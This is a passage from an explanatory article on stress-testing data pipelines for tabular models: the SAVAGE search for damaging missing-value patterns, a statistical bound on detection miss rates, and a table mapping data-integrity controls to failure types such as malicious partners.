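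1. It chooses which columns determine where the errors occur. It starts with single columns, keeps the most damaging choices and tries adding another column to each.
2. For each choice, it searches for the most damaging values, such as an age range and the probability that a row in that range loses an entry.

After every attempt, SAVAGE runs the whole pipeline, including cleaning and training, and evaluates the resulting model on test data. It requires no information about how the pipeline works internally.

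Missing values in real data often follow a pattern. The researchers examined 398 public census tables with gaps in more than 1,100 columns. For 91% of those columns, they could use the other columns to predict which entries were missing, with an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines the share of missing entries that are correctly identified with the share of entries predicted to be missing that actually are, and a perfect score is 1.

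In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues deleted values from a dataset of about 45,000 people, cleaned the data with a tool called BoostClean and trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000. The table gives the model's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random person who earns less (0.5 for guessing).

| How they chose the errors | 10% of rows affected | 30% | 50% |
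|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of 100 random attempts | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| BackGrad, an existing poisoning attack | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| GradCancel, another poisoning attack | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| SAVAGE | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 |

SAVAGE made the model almost useless with errors in 10% of the rows. An assessor who ran only the 100 random attempts would have concluded that the pipeline could tolerate missing values in half its rows.

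Errors that people design can also be too mild. On 905 records of diabetes patients and healthy people, a model scored an F1 of 0.95 with clean data. With errors in 30% of rows, it scored 0.87 under patterns that earlier researchers had written by hand, but only 0.36 under the pattern that SAVAGE found. That pattern hid values for people with diabetes who had no family history of it and had been pregnant at most twice.

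SAVAGE could use the correct labels when it chose where to put errors. A loose wire causes errors whether or not a shipment spoiled, so these results overstate the harm from many accidents. They are more relevant to a partner who knows the outcomes and wants to hide some of them. Zhu and colleagues argue that missing values can also depend on the outcome without an attacker, which is plausible if, for example, staff stop recording temperatures once a shipment has obviously spoiled.

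The search took less than 20 minutes on a sample of 30,000 mortgage applications, even with slow cleaning tools. Zhu and colleagues estimated that it would take 17.8 hours on all 3.2 million, but errors found on a 1% sample did similar damage to the full set. The test is therefore quick enough to be practical for a small tabular model.

The researchers go too far when they write that their approach can assure users that a pipeline is robust against realistic worst-case errors, because the program tries only some of the possible error patterns and could miss a worse one. In these tests it also looked for general losses of accuracy or fairness, which a backdoor might not cause. It measures harm to the model, so the assessor has to check separately whether any alarm went off.

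### What a perfect score proves

Suppose the assessor plants 100 corruptions and the pipeline catches all of them. If its true miss rate is *q* and the corruptions are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

Even if the pipeline catches all 100 corruptions, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. This upper bound is 14% with 20 corruptions and 1% with 300. If the pipeline misses one of the 100, the bound rises to about 4.7%.

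The bound applies only to corruptions drawn in the same way as the ones in the test. If all 100 were sudden jumps of 5 °C, the bound does not cover a reading that rises by 0.1 °C a week. If the assessor plants 20 corruptions of each of five kinds and the pipeline catches every one, the bound for each kind is 14%. Also, 100 copies of one error at one store do not count as 100 independent tests.

Someone who wants to cheat the distributor won't pick errors at random from the assessor's list. The assessor should therefore report the miss rate for ordinary faults, with its bound, separately from the worst damage that a deliberate search found. The second result has no such bound, because a better search might find worse damage.

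### Which control covers which failure

The last step is to compare the controls with the ways the pipeline could fail. In the table below, "compromised operator" means that an attacker or dishonest employee controls the distributor's own systems. That person could edit the results of most internal checks, so the assessor needs outside evidence, such as the log roots that partners received by email.

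"Yes" means that a control working as designed normally reveals the failure, and "partly" means that it reveals or limits only some cases. The columns for false sensor readings and malicious partners contain no "yes", so an operator worried about these failures has to combine several partial controls and test them together.

| Control | Altered in transit | False at the sensor | Wrong at the supplier | Malicious partner | Compromised operator |
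|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Yes, after signing | No | No | No | Partly, if outsiders hold copies |
| Device identity and attestation | Partly, if someone altered the gateway's software | Partly, if someone altered the firmware | No | No | Partly, if training runs in an enclave |
| Range, rate and physics checks | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Comparison with an independent source | Partly, if the change is large | Partly, if the attacker can't reach both | Partly, if they share no supplier | Partly, if another source exists | No |
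| Recalculation from raw fields | Partly | No | Yes, for calculation errors | Partly | Partly, if an outsider does it |
| Leaving out a source and testing the model | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, but misses most backdoors | No |
| Robust aggregation of updates | No | Partly, if few participants are affected | Partly, if few participants use that supplier | Partly, if few partners are malicious | No |
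| Append-only log with roots held by partners | Partly, by locating the change | No | No | Partly, by showing who sent the data | Yes, for rewritten entries |
| Contract with correction notices and audit rights | No | Partly, through inspections | Partly, once the supplier notices | Partly, by deterring fraud | Partly, if partners can audit the operator |
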